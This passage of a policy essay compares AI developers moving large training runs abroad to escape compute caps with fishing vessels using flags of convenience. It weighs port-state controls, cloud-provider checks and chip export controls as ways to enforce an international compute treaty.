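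The rental figure assumes $2.50 per H100 per hour, near the typical price in 2025. A 10^26 run uses about 69 million chip-hours, while a 10^24 run uses about 694,000 and would cost $1.7 million. These sums are small for a leading developer. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

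Building the data center takes the longest because of the time needed to get electricity. Operators in China have completed 100 megawatts in 12 months, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). In parts of the United States, a grid connection can take years, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). A developer in a great hurry can build faster, as Elon Musk's company xAI did in 2024 when it installed 100,000 H100s in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days, partly by bringing in its own gas turbines. But xAI had the building, the chips and a friendly local government, and a company moving abroad to avoid a treaty might lack all three.

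Renting is quicker because the data centre is already built, and little has to be moved. In June 2025, according to an Asia Times summary, the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre. The newspaper found no apparent breach of any law. At the usual eight chips per server, the engineers had about 2,400 chips, enough to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in 12 days if the chips were as fast as H100s.

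They probably carried drives because they had so much data. Text takes up far less space. The 2.4 trillion tokens in the earlier 70-billion-parameter example come to about 10 terabytes, which fits on one large drive or can be sent over an ordinary business connection in a day. The finished model is smaller still. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, which a fast link of 10 gigabits per second can send abroad in under half an hour.

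A company can even move in the middle of a run. Developers regularly save the state of a model during training to recover from hardware failures. The saved files are several times larger than the finished model, but a fast link can still transfer them in a few hours, and training can resume on chips in another country. The law of the sea restricts changes of flag during a voyage. For training runs, the practical obstacle to a sudden move is finding a second cluster that is available.

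ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has rented chips abroad through a subsidiary. Morales reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (2026) that its Singapore subsidiary, Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, signed a deal with Nscale, a British data-centre company, for B200s in Norway. The deal covered 2,304 chips and brought in nearly three-quarters of Nscale's sales in 2025, according to Dina in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (2026). Nscale's filing for a stock-market listing did not name ByteDance. With each B200 running a little over twice as fast as an H100, these chips could complete a 10^24 run in less than six days, but a 10^26 run would take them about a year and a half.

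The deal connected a Chinese parent, a Singaporean customer, a British operator, a Norwegian site and American chips. The arrangement resembles those used by owners of fishing vessels, but ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary does less for it than a shell company does for a shipowner. Registering a ship through a Liberian company brings it under Liberian law on the high seas, whereas machines in Norway stay under Norwegian law even if a Singaporean company rents them. The subsidiary helps where a rule depends on the customer's nationality, or where an official has to work out who the customer is.

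None of these routes moves the whole company. Large developers also need chips for research experiments and for answering users' requests, and Brookings reports that both uses appear to take a growing share of computing. A developer that sent only its largest training run abroad would leave most of its staff, customers and other machines where they were.

### Cheap power is not enough

Countries with cheap electricity and cool weather would be the obvious havens if relocation were mainly a matter of cost. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper from July 2026, tests whether such countries could sell computation to the rest of the world. It models trade among 85 countries, each with its own production cost and limited capacity. Distance adds a cost because of network delays. A buyer's distrust of the country where its data would sit adds another, which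 Lokshin calls a sovereignty premium. The paper also corrects for energy subsidies, which make some countries look cheaper than they are.

The cost of producing computation differed by only 12 to 20 percent between countries. Hardware accounts for about 90 percent of that cost, and chips have a world price, so cheap electricity affects only a small part of the bill. Several developing countries were among the cheapest producers, but nearly all of their export potential disappeared once Lokshin accounted for distrust among buyers in rich countries. Expensive credit also hurt them. If a local operator pays ten percentage points more for capital than a large American cloud company, each chip-hour costs about $0.29 more, roughly four times the whole difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest countries.

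Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has only 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity and almost no foreign investment to build more. Malaysia, India and Brazil receive the most such investment among developing countries, and all three rank in the middle on cost. Lokshin concludes that countries lack credibility more than they lack cheap power. Buyers look for enforceable data rules, stable regulation, reliable power contracts and a government on good terms with their own.

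For a 10^26 run, the $0.29 financing penalty adds about $20 million, and differences in electricity costs amount to about $5 million. Neither would stop a company that a compute cap would otherwise prevent from training the model. Such a company might also accept a host that an ordinary bank or hospital would avoid, so Lokshin's sovereignty premium probably overstates how much distrust would deter it.

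A shipowner who quarrels with a registry can register the ship elsewhere, but a company that builds a data centre abroad can't move it, and the host country could seize the chips, copy the model or raise the price of power. Brookings warns that even friendly host states may gain leverage over American companies in this way, and that leaving would be costly. War is another risk. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data-centre facilities in the Middle East. A company that rents has less to lose, since the operator owns the hardware, but it still has to trust the operator and the operator's government with the model.

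### Chinese developers in South-East Asia

The best evidence on relocation comes from Chinese developers avoiding a different rule, the US restrictions on exporting advanced Nvidia chips to China. For years, the United States did little to stop Chinese companies from using the same chips in other countries. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in data centres across South-East Asia, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). The practice grew steadily after April 2025, when Washington moved to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Singapore and Malaysia were the main locations. The companies typically leased data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran, and one operator in Singapore described the business as "all legally compliant".

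DeepSeek trained its models in China. It had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the export bans and was working with Huawei on Chinese ones. The others could not move all their training abroad, because Chinese law bars companies from taking private data out of the country. When a Chinese client wanted a model adapted to its own records, that training had to stay in China.

By 2026 this had become a large industry. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) estimates that 32 percent of working capacity in those three countries and Singapore has a Chinese owner or tenant. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 percent. Fishing has a similar uncertainty,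 because nobody knows how many locally registered trawlers have foreign owners. Garcia Herrero also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented overseas machines make up 23 percent of China's computing power in 2026. About two-thirds of the overseas demand is for South-East Asia.

Chinese companies could also have rented American chips inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, thinks some probably do, but most prefer third countries because the US government has more legal and practical power to gather intelligence at home. If so, these companies considered who might be watching them when they chose a jurisdiction, much as a shipowner does when choosing a flag.

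Demand has also spread well beyond Asia. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026) reports that ByteDance is considering a second phase of its data-centre project at the port of Pecém in north-eastern Brazil. Early in November 2026, Chinese firms were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington could restrict it, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). A US licensing rule restricted that capacity later that month. By 1 December, Nvidia had told South-East Asian partners it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. A day later, Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reported that the largest Chinese companies were moving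 their spending to Chinese chips.

These companies' experience is good evidence that relocation is practical. Within about seven months of the H20 restriction, two of the world's leading developers were training their newest models in other countries, and the hosts welcomed the business. Their experience also shows how much the arrangement depends on the country that controls the chips. But it is weak evidence about how many companies would move to avoid a cap, or how host governments would respond if a powerful coalition objected, because these companies went abroad to get better chips and no law at home limited what they could train.

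### Which states could become havens

Landlocked Mongolia could sell flags to fishing vessels because a registry needs little more than an office. A haven for large training runs needs a power supply, a stock of advanced chips and a government that AI companies trust not to seize the chips. For a 10^26 FLOP run today, the likely havens are countries that already have many data centres or can pay for them quickly, such as Malaysia, Brazil or the Gulf monarchies. Brookings notes that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can offer cheap energy, permissive siting rules and state investment funds. These countries might not stay outside a treaty, however, because their dependence on American chips gives them a strong reason to join one that the United States supported.

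The United States and China are by far the largest potential havens. Everlyn and colleagues put data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States and more than 24 in China. The rest of Asia and the Pacific has about 15 gigawatts, Europe, the Middle East and Africa about 14, and Latin America about 2. If both countries joined a cap, it would cover over 70 percent of this capacity. The rest would still be large compared with the 140 megawatts that a 10^26 run needs, which is about 7 percent of Latin America's capacity and 1 percent of that in the rest of Asia and the Pacific. Most of these data centres hold ordinary servers, so the number of AI chips in them limits training more than power does.

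Smaller countries are trying to enter the market. Armenia is deploying 50,000 AI chips as part of a $4 billion investment, according to Lokshin, who also lists billion-dollar projects in Kenya and a proposed $25 billion OpenAI complex in Argentina. Even if Armenia's chips were no faster than H100s, together they could complete a 10^26 run in about 58 days. Efficiency gains would put such capabilities within reach of more countries. At the sixfold rate, a run two years from now that matched today's 10^26 models would need about 2,800 chips and 4 megawatts, which is less than Kyrgyzstan's present capacity. At the threefold rate it would need 15 megawatts, which a poor country with a hydroelectric dam could still easily supply. The possible havens for a given capability could therefore grow from a few dozen countries to almost any country that can get the chips.

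### Data centres under foreign law

A flag is useful to a shipowner because it separates the law that governs a ship from the place where the ship is. Data centres normally lack this separation, but some governments have begun to create it.

In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg agreed that Estonia could keep copies of its essential government records in a data centre in Luxembourg. Luxembourg promised to treat the premises much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. Estonia wanted a safe copy in case of invasion or a crippling cyberattack. Monaco later made a similar agreement with Luxembourg. In 2018 Bahrain extended the idea to commercial customers by decreeing that data foreign clients store in its data centres can remain subject to the law of the client's country.

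In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published for comment a draft Global AI Hub Law that describes three kinds of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government would run a data centre in Saudi Arabia for its own use and under its own law. In an extended hub, a company could run one under the law of a foreign government that has made an agreement with Saudi Arabia. In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would host customers' content under the law of a designated foreign state, whose courts could issue orders about that content.

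The virtual hub is the closest of these to a flag, since a customer could choose a provider partly for the law that came with it. But the Saudi government would decide which states to designate, whereas a shipowner can choose among dozens of registries without asking anyone. The draft also deals mainly with who may read or demand data. A government can accept foreign law on access to data and still limit how much computation takes place on its soil.

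The effect on a compute cap would depend on which country's law governed the data centre. If the United States had joined the cap and American law governed a data centre in a country outside the treaty, the arrangement could extend the cap to a place it would not otherwise reach. It would be more worrying if a treaty member hosted a hub under a non-member's law and promised not to enter it, because a company could then train a prohibited model inside the treaty's own territory. The host would be in breach under Scher and colleagues' draft, but inspecting the hub would break its promise. Negotiators could avoid this conflict by stating in the treaty that no such immunity covers large training runs.

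### At sea and in orbit

In October 2023, Del Complex announced a fictional floating data centre, the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster. Del Complex is an art project by Sterling Crispin, an American artist and software developer, who presents it as an "alternate reality corporation". The announcement described barges, each carrying more than 10,000 H100s, that would sit in international waters beyond the reach of AI regulation and claim to be sovereign states. It came on the day that President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and some readers took it seriously.

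The legal claim would have failed anyway. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, no one can acquire sovereignty over any part of the high seas, and an artificial island has no territorial waters of its own. Within 200 nautical miles of a coast, the coastal state has jurisdiction over installations built for economic purposes. Farther out, a ship without a flag has no state to protect it, and a foreign warship may board it to check its nationality.

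An AI company could use a flag of convenience in the literal sense only if its data centre were a ship. An owner could fit out a ship with chips and register it in a non-party, whose law would then govern the training run on the high seas. A ship's generators have enough spare capacity for a 10^24 run, which would need 1.4 megawatts. A 10^26 run would need 140 megawatts, and floating power stations of that size exist. At 200 grams of fuel per kilowatt-hour, a 29-day run at that power would burn almost 20,000 tonnes, so tankers would have to refuel the ship at sea, as they do longliners. The ship would be hard to hide and, with billions of dollars of chips aboard, expensive to lose.

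Real projects have stayed close to shore. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 to test whether they would be more reliable there, and a Chinese company has built underwater data centres off Hainan. Both companies chose the sea for cooling and stayed in waters where the coastal state's law applies.

Satellites offer another way to move training off national territory. In November 2025, the American company Starcloud launched one carrying a single H100. At 40 percent utilisation, that chip would take 79 years to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run. But in January 2026, SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres.

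Space law also assigns each object to a state, but changing that state is harder than changing a ship's flag. Under Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it in orbit. A 1975 convention on registration allows only a launching state to register an object, meaning a state that launches it, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. A company whose satellite is already in orbit can't simply register it in a country that had no part in the launch. Article VI of the 1967 treaty also makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space and requires the appropriate state to authorise and continuously supervise them. The law of the sea has no equally direct rule about shipowners.

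A company could still have a country outside the treaty arrange the launch, so that this country could be the state of registry. But most of the world's launch capacity is in the United States and China, and if both belonged to the treaty, either could refuse the launch.

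## Inspection and refusal at the port

A fishing vessel under a permissive flag can avoid its flag state's inspectors for years, but its owner still has to sell the catch, and nearly all fish reaches the market through a port. The government that controls the port can act even if the flag state will not.

### Why a port state may act

A port lies in a state's internal waters, where the state has the same sovereignty as on land. Foreign ships have no general right to enter, except in distress. The International Court of Justice confirmed in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that a coastal state may regulate access to its ports. Chile restated the principle when it ratified the FAO Agreement on Port State Measures (PSMA), the main treaty on port controls for fishing. In its declaration, which appears in tralac's *Agreement on Port State Measures status as at 29 March 2016* (2016), Chile reserved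 the right to refuse entry or set stricter rules than the treaty does.

Entry is therefore a privilege, and a government can attach conditions to it. A treaty cannot bind a flag state that has not joined it, but the government can still deny the vessel's owner the use of its port.

A port state can refuse entry, withhold fuel or detain an unsafe ship, but it usually has a weaker claim to punish the crew for what they did on the high seas. Trade law can also limit port bans. In 2000 the European Community complained to the World Trade Organization that Chile was obstructing trade by barring Spanish vessels from landing swordfish in its ports. The two sides settled, so the organisation never ruled on how far a country may go in banning ships from its ports.

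### Merchant ships and the Paris Memorandum

Governments first organised port controls on a large scale for merchant ships. In March 1978 the Liberian-flagged supertanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and caused a massive oil spill. European maritime authorities had just agreed to check working conditions on foreign ships, and the public outcry pushed them to add checks on safety and pollution, according to IAPH's *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*. Fourteen countries signed the broader agreement in January 1982. According to Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, it now has 27 member authorities, covering most of coastal Europe and Canada, with Russia suspended.

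The consolidated text of the *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (Centre for International Law, 1982) lists 17 existing conventions and protocols on matters such as safety, pollution and crew welfare, and adds no new standards for ships. Each national authority enforces the ones its state has joined. Its inspectors give every ship a risk profile and inspect riskier ships more often. If a ship is clearly hazardous, they can detain it until the owner removes the hazard. The owner pays for the inspection and may appeal the detention, but the ship stays in port during the appeal.

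Ships that inspectors detain repeatedly can lose access to the whole region. A ship whose flag has a poor or middling record faces a ban after its third detention within two or three years. The first ban lasts at least three months, the second a year and the third at least two years, and a further detention makes the ban permanent. A port may still admit a banned ship in an emergency.

The most important clause for non-parties is section 2.4, under which their ships get "no more favourable treatment" than those of parties. A ship from a state outside the pollution convention, for example, has no certificate under it, so the inspector examines the ship in more detail than usual, following the same procedures as for a member's ship. If the ship's condition isn't compatible with the convention's aims, the authority restricts it until it offers a comparable level of protection. RISK4SEA's *Ships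 of Non-Parties* notes that several shipping treaties contain the same clause, including the main conventions on pollution and crew training. An owner who chooses a non-party flag to avoid a convention still has to meet its standards to trade with Europe, and can expect longer inspections.

The authorities also had a commercial reason to act together. A port that inspects strictly can lose business to a laxer one nearby, and the memorandum's preamble mentions the need to avoid distorting competition between ports. Common rules and a shared database reduce this risk within the region, but not the risk of losing business to laxer ports in other regions.

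In 2025 inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections, found deficiencies in 9,879 of them, detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*. The detention rate was 4.18 percent, up from 4.03 percent in 2024 (Paris MoU, 2026). A rising rate could mean that ships are getting worse or that inspectors are choosing them better, and it doesn't measure how many owners repaired their ships because they expected an inspection. Tokyo MOU, the equivalent organisation for Asia and the Pacific, has also reported that the number of under-performing ships grew for three years.

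A merchant-ship inspector mostly looks for faults that are still present, such as a fire door that does not close. A fisheries inspector has a harder task because the offence may have happened weeks earlier and a thousand miles away, and a legally caught toothfish looks the same as a poached one. Port controls on fishing therefore depend much more on records and help from other governments.

### The Port State Measures Agreement, step by step

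FAO's members adopted the PSMA in November 2009, and it took effect in June 2016. According to the treaty text published by FAO, a party applies the agreement to vessels that do not fly its own flag, including the refrigerated carriers and tankers that serve fishing boats. A party may exempt small subsistence boats from neighbouring countries and container ships whose only fish has already passed through a port.

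The U.S. Senate's *Senate Treaty Document 112-4* summarises the main duties, and the Centre for International Law's *2009 Agreement on Port State Measures* (2009) gives the articles in order. In practice, a port call goes as follows.

1. **Designated ports.** The government names the ports that foreign fishing vessels may use and must have enough capacity to inspect vessels there.
2. **Advance request.** Before arrival, the vessel sends its identity, flag, owner, fishing licences, recent transfers at sea and the catch on board.
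3. **Check.** Officials compare the request with licences, tracking data and lists of known illegal vessels.
4. **Entry or refusal.** If officials have sufficient proof of IUU fishing, they must refuse entry, or admit the vessel only to inspect it and take action at least as effective as refusal. A vessel in distress may still enter.
5. **Inspection.** Inspectors examine the papers, fishing gear and hold of a selection of vessels, giving priority to those that other ports have refused.
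6. **Denial of services.** A vessel that fails the checks may not land, transfer or process its fish, refuel, resupply or go into dry dock. It still receives whatever is essential for the crew's health or the vessel's safety.
7. **Notice to other states.** The port state sends the results to the flag state and, where relevant, to coastal states, regional fisheries bodies, FAO and the captain's home country.

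In the sixth step, port officials can ask the flag state to confirm that the crew caught the fish under the relevant regional body's rules. If the flag state does not reply within a reasonable time, the port must refuse to serve the vessel. A flag state that ignores these requests therefore makes its flag less useful to its customers. If officials have reasonable grounds to suspect IUU fishing, those responsible for the vessel must show that it followed the rules.

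The treaty also uses the 2001 definition of IUU fishing, so a port can refuse a reflagged vessel even if its flag state has broken no commitment. Lawyers who object to that definition argue that this imposes a regional body's rules on states that never accepted them. Others reply that the port state is only deciding who may use its own territory.

### Evidence from vessel tracking

Nobody has measured how much illegal fish the treaty keeps off the market, so researchers have instead studied where vessels go. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Port State Measures Agreement Implementation Improves, Reducing Opportunities for Illegally Caught Fish* (2026) reports on three rounds of research that Pew commissioned. The researchers followed vessels through the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's position to prevent collisions. The latest round, published in 2025, covers about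 2 million port calls made in 2023.

The researchers scored each coastal state from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk) on a set of indicators and averaged the scores. Internal indicators describe the state, including its level of corruption and its record of following regional port rules. External indicators describe the vessels that visit, including how many fly flags of convenience.

| | 2017 | 2020 | 2023 |
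|---|---|---|---|
| Internal risk | 2.30 | 2.23 | 2.12 |
| External risk | 2.48 | 2.52 | 2.40 |
| Overall risk | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.25 |
| Visits by foreign vessels, relative to all visits | 5.21% | 2.93% | 2.65% |

These scores cannot establish that the treaty works, although Pew concludes that its effectiveness "seems established". One of the internal indicators is whether a state has joined the PSMA, so joining improves a state's score even if nothing changes at its ports. Risk also fell in states that had not joined. Pew suggests that port rules adopted by regional fisheries bodies may explain this, but a general improvement unrelated to the treaty could also explain it.

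The researchers could also map more of the fishing voyages in the latest round, about three-quarters compared with half in the first, so they were comparing different sets of vessels. Many of the added vessels land their catch at home, which helps to explain why the foreign share fell even though the number of foreign visits rose by 37 percent. Some entries are probably wrong. Of the 694 foreign visits recorded in Dubai in 2023, 677 were attributed to a single vessel.

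Elizabeth Selig and colleagues focused on large vessels that fish on the high seas, for which port controls matter most. Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions' *More scrutiny of domestic fishing fleets at ports* describes their study, which *Science Advances* published in September 2025. They used satellite data on vessels over 300 gross tons to compare the five years before and after the treaty took effect, and estimated each catch from engine power and hours spent fishing. Between 2016 and 2021, the share of the estimated catch landed at treaty parties' ports doubled, and the distance vessels had to travel to a port outside the treaty nearly doubled.

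Both changes could have happened without any captain choosing a different port. When a country joins the treaty, all landings in its ports start to count as landings in a treaty country, and local vessels have to travel farther to reach a port outside the treaty. The longer trip still burdens an owner who wants to avoid inspection, because the vessel burns more fuel and loses fishing time. But the study doesn't establish how many owners stopped fishing illegally because of the extra distance.

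Selig and colleagues also found that vessels that had changed flag made 30 percent more visits to parties' ports than in 2010–2015. Some owners may have reflagged to the port state itself, since the treaty's inspections apply to foreign vessels. Others may have changed flag to gain fishing rights or for tax reasons, and better tracking may have added to the count. A stronger test, which neither study runs, would compare ports in countries that had already joined the treaty with similar ports in countries that joined later, and would count refusals and confirmed illegal landings.

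### Domestic fleets and China's accession

Pew found that foreign vessels make under 3 percent of port visits, but that figure covers all tracked fishing vessels, including huge numbers of coastal boats that land at home. Among the high-seas fishing vessels that Selig and colleagues studied, domestic vessels made 66 percent of port visits in 2021 and foreign vessels made about a third. Inspections of foreign vessels therefore cover a large share of landings by the fleets most likely to escape a treaty by changing flag.

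That share is shrinking, however. Domestic vessels made only 45 percent of these visits in 2015. The pandemic may account for part of the change, since some ports that serve foreign fleets cut back their operations. But Selig and colleagues identify three ways in which owners could use domestic flags to avoid inspection:

- A vessel can take the flag of the country where it plans to land its catch.
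- A fishing boat and the carrier that collects its fish can both fly the landing country's flag.
- A vessel can use the flag of an overseas territory if the port treats it as domestic.

Article 20 of the PSMA is meant to prevent this by requiring each party to control its own vessels at least as effectively as it controls foreign ones. The article does not require identical inspections, and Pew finds that governments have largely neglected it.

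Article 20 matters most in China, which has the world's largest distant-water fleet and the world's ten busiest fishing ports by number of visits. China deposited its accession on 17 March 2025, and the treaty took effect for it on 16 April. Chinese vessels made more than 99 percent of the visits to those ten ports in 2023. If China only inspects foreign vessels, its membership will have little effect on what its ports receive.

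Chen and Wang (2025), in *China's ratification of the agreement on port state measures*, give several reasons why China joined the treaty. While China was outside it, parties could inspect Chinese vessels and refuse them access to ports, but China could not use the treaty's procedures for settling disputes. China also wanted to answer criticism of its fleet and gain influence over future rules. If Chen and Wang are right about the first reason, port controls helped persuade China to join. However, they suggest that rivalry with the United States may have been the deciding factor, so China's decision is only modest evidence that refusing port access persuades countries to join.

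China joined the treaty more than 15 years after FAO's members adopted it. *China’s accession to the port state measures agreement* (2025) points out that the country's fisheries law had no clear procedure for approving foreign vessels' entry, and that separate departments ran fishing ports and other ports. Officials were also concerned about the borrowed definition of IUU fishing. In October 2025, Chen and Wang wrote that China had not finished adapting its laws.

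They also warn of "port shopping", in which owners look for the most lenient port among the countries in the treaty. This can happen even in the European Union, where inspections and penalties differ between members. Sharing information would help a port recognise a vessel that another has refused. FAO's electronic exchange system has operated since 2023, but Pew reports that governments do not yet use it fully and that FAO's global register of vessels is incomplete.

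### What an AI developer must come back to

A vessel needs a port every few weeks or months, and a refusal can leave its owner with a hold full of fish and nowhere to sell it. A similar checkpoint for AI would have to control something that a developer needs repeatedly and that a government inside the agreement could withhold.

| Possible checkpoint | When a developer needs it | Who could refuse | Main way around it |
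|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | At the start, then every few years | Chip companies and their governments | Smuggling, or a supplier outside the agreement |
| Repairs and software updates | Now and then | The manufacturer | Spare chips, local repairs and old software |
| Rented computing | Throughout training | The cloud provider | Owning the chips, or renting outside the agreement |
| Network connection | Briefly, before and after training | The host state and network operators | Carrying the data on drives |
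| Electricity | Throughout training | The host state and its power companies | Generators on site |

The network is the weakest of these points of control. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but that traffic stays inside the data centre. The training text and the finished model can each fit on a few drives, so blocking the connection would inconvenience the developer for only a few days. The developer needs a lasting connection to sell the model's services online, but by then the forbidden training is already done.

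A training run needs electricity throughout, and a 10^26 FLOP run uses as much as a small city. But the host state usually controls the supply, and a host that has chosen to stay outside the agreement has no reason to cut it. Foreign governments would have leverage only where the host imports its power or fuel, and cutting off those imports could also black out homes and hospitals. This leaves cloud providers and the chip supply as the most plausible checkpoints.

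### Cloud providers as checkpoints

A developer that rents its chips depends on the provider for the whole of a training run. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that governments should give these providers a role like that of banks in preventing money laundering. The providers would have four tasks:

- protect models and data from theft
- keep records of who uses how much computation
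- verify customers' identities and check what kind of work they are doing
- cut off customers who break the rules

Providers already have much of the information they would need. They bill by the chip-hour, which converts easily into an upper estimate of FLOP. Heim and colleagues think that basic technical data on how the chips are working would probably also let a provider distinguish large-scale training from inference, the use of a finished model. Providers could not check what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

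A cloud provider can also act earlier than a port, because it can stop a training run before the model is finished. When a vessel arrives in port, the fish are already dead, and a refusal protects the stock only by discouraging the next voyage. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, make the provider's ability to intervene their main argument for controlling rented computing. A government cannot recall a chip it has allowed a company to export, or control what the buyer does with it, but a provider can shut off remote access at any time.

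A developer could try to stay below the reporting limit by dividing its run among providers, since it can save a partly trained model and resume training elsewhere. If it completed a third of a 10^24 FLOP run with each of three providers, each would see only about 231,000 of the 694,000 chip-hours. Detecting this would require the providers to share records, and Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would need such cooperation. It would also require identifying the developer behind any shell companies, much as a port inspector has to identify a renamed vessel.

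Another difficulty is that many leading AI companies run their own data centres or partner closely with companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing that a company supplies to itself. But a company that reports on its own model training has a conflict of interest that an independent provider does not have, so a government would need its own inspectors to check the reports.

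Above all, providers outside the agreement would have no duty to check anyone. Heim and colleagues write that many countries would need to adopt their scheme, because AI work could otherwise move to places with less oversight. A national scheme can also be fragile. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their training of powerful models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Cloud checks therefore work well against a developer that rents chips inside the agreement, but are weak if the developer owns or rents them outside it.

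### Refusing chips to outsiders

Chip controls could reach both of those cases, because data centres outside the agreement also depend on chip suppliers. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of that treaty may supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons only under international safeguards. In the AI version, an international agency would set safeguards for large training runs and monitor whether countries followed them. Members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country that did not. Belfield argues that states with rules of their own would not want to supply a "compute haven", a term modelled on "tax haven".

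He suggests building the system in four stages:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies report every sale to a registry.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for passing the chip on lawfully, and inspectors carry out random audits.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, such as checks on a chip's location.
4. Members withhold advanced chips from countries that do not take part in the agency's safeguards.

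Belfield thinks the registry could begin with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The PSMA needs the cooperation of port officials in more than 100 countries, and a ship's owner can still use a port outside the agreement. The most advanced chips depend on companies in a handful of places, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so far fewer governments could control access to them.

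One large supplier outside the group could undo this advantage. Belfield expected the AI agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, but Chinese companies also make AI chips. If China sold them freely, it would be like a large port outside the PSMA. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by making China one of the two leaders of their coalition, which is a much harder diplomatic task.

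Their draft is also stricter. Scher and colleagues would monitor chips from the factory onward and halt production wherever monitoring was impossible. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but sales to non-parties would face a presumption of denial. The same rules would apply to the machines that make chips, which worry them more because a factory can produce chips for many years. Even between members, transferring these machines would require the unanimous agreement of the coalition's Executive Council, in case the buyer later left the agreement. The council could also limit each year's production to keep members from building up large stocks.

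Under the draft, non-parties could still rent chips inside member countries as long as the coalition monitored their use. This resembles "no more favourable treatment" in shipping, since foreign customers may use the facility if they accept the same rules as everyone else. Scher and colleagues add that the coalition could ban this access if necessary. Their rule on chip sales is less selective than port control. A port can refuse one vessel and admit another under the same flag, but a sales ban affects all universities and hospitals in a non-party that want powerful computers. Negotiators could soften it by letting a company in a non-party buy chips if the company and its government accepted permanent inspection.

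Belfield acknowledges that his proposal would encourage smuggling and homegrown chipmaking, and that countries might resent being divided into those that may buy chips and those that may not. The proposal also assumes that the best models will need ever more computation. He thought a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP was possible by 2030, which would take tens of millions of H100s. A country could hardly smuggle that many, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed far fewer. Belfield concedes that large improvements in training methods would weaken the case for his agreement.

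### Chips already delivered

A fishing vessel with a full hold still needs a port, but a data centre can keep training without another delivery once it has its chips. If Armenia's planned 50,000 chips were as fast as H100s and worked for four years, they could complete about 25 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Scher and colleagues would require members to locate and register their existing chip clusters within 120 days, because the danger depends on the total number of unmonitored chips, even if new ones are controlled. That requirement would not cover chips already in non-member countries.

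The most common reply from supporters of chip controls is that chips do not stay useful for long. Scher and colleagues put the typical life of an AI chip at only a few years. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations overtake them so quickly that a company without fresh supplies cannot compete at the frontier. This is a good argument about competition, but it is less convincing for a fixed compute cap, because an old chip performs as many operations as it did when new, and better training methods achieve more with each operation.

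Suppose a non-party has 10,000 H100s when the coalition cuts off its supply, a tenth of the working chips fail each year, and training methods keep improving threefold a year. The table shows how long the remaining chips would take to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

| Years after the cut-off | Working chips | FLOP needed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10^26 | 289 days |
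| 1 | 9,000 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 107 days |
| 2 | 8,100 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 40 days |
| 3 | 7,290 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 15 days |

At that rate of progress, two-thirds of the chips would have to fail each year to keep the training time from falling. The draft's ban on research into better training methods is meant to stop such progress. If the ban succeeded completely, the 7,290 chips left after three years would need about 13 months for the same run. Cutting off supply would keep a haven from growing and slow its training over time, but would not soon end its ability to train AI.

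Refusing service gives the coalition less leverage, because it would mainly hurt owners that had not planned for it. A manufacturer could make a large cluster less reliable by refusing to replace faulty chips or supply new software, but an owner that expected this could buy spare chips in advance, take parts from broken servers and keep using software that already worked.

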